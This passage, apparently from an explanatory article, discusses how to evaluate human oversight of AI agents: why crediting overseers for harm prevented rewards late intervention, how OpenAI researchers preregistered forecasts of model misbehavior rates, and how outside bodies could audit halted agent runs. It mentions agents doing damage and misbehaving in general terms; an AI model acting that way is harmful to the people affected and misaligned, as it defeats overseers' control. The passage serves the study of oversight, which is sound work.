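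Grading individual overseers by the harm they prevent would also encourage them to act late. An overseer who stops an agent when it has a 5 percent chance of causing harm gets credit for preventing 0.05 harms on average. One who waits until the chance is 80 percent gets credit for 0.8, although by then some agents will already have done damage. A company should therefore use these estimates to judge its oversight system as a whole, and also count the harms that occurred because overseers waited too long.

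Committing to the method in advance limits how much a company can adjust the result. The OpenAI researchers registered three hypotheses for their forecasts, and one failed. Their method did not predict misbehavior better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. They published this result along with the favorable ones.

Independent checks are harder to arrange because the records are private. OpenAI acknowledges that the best evidence about how its models behave is often available only to the company. Its researchers tried making forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, instead. Those forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. That is accurate enough to be useful to outsiders who study chatbots, but WildChat contains no interrupted agent runs. For halted agents,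 an outside body would need access to the company's records, and it should choose the sample of halts itself, before anyone knows which ones the company can replay.
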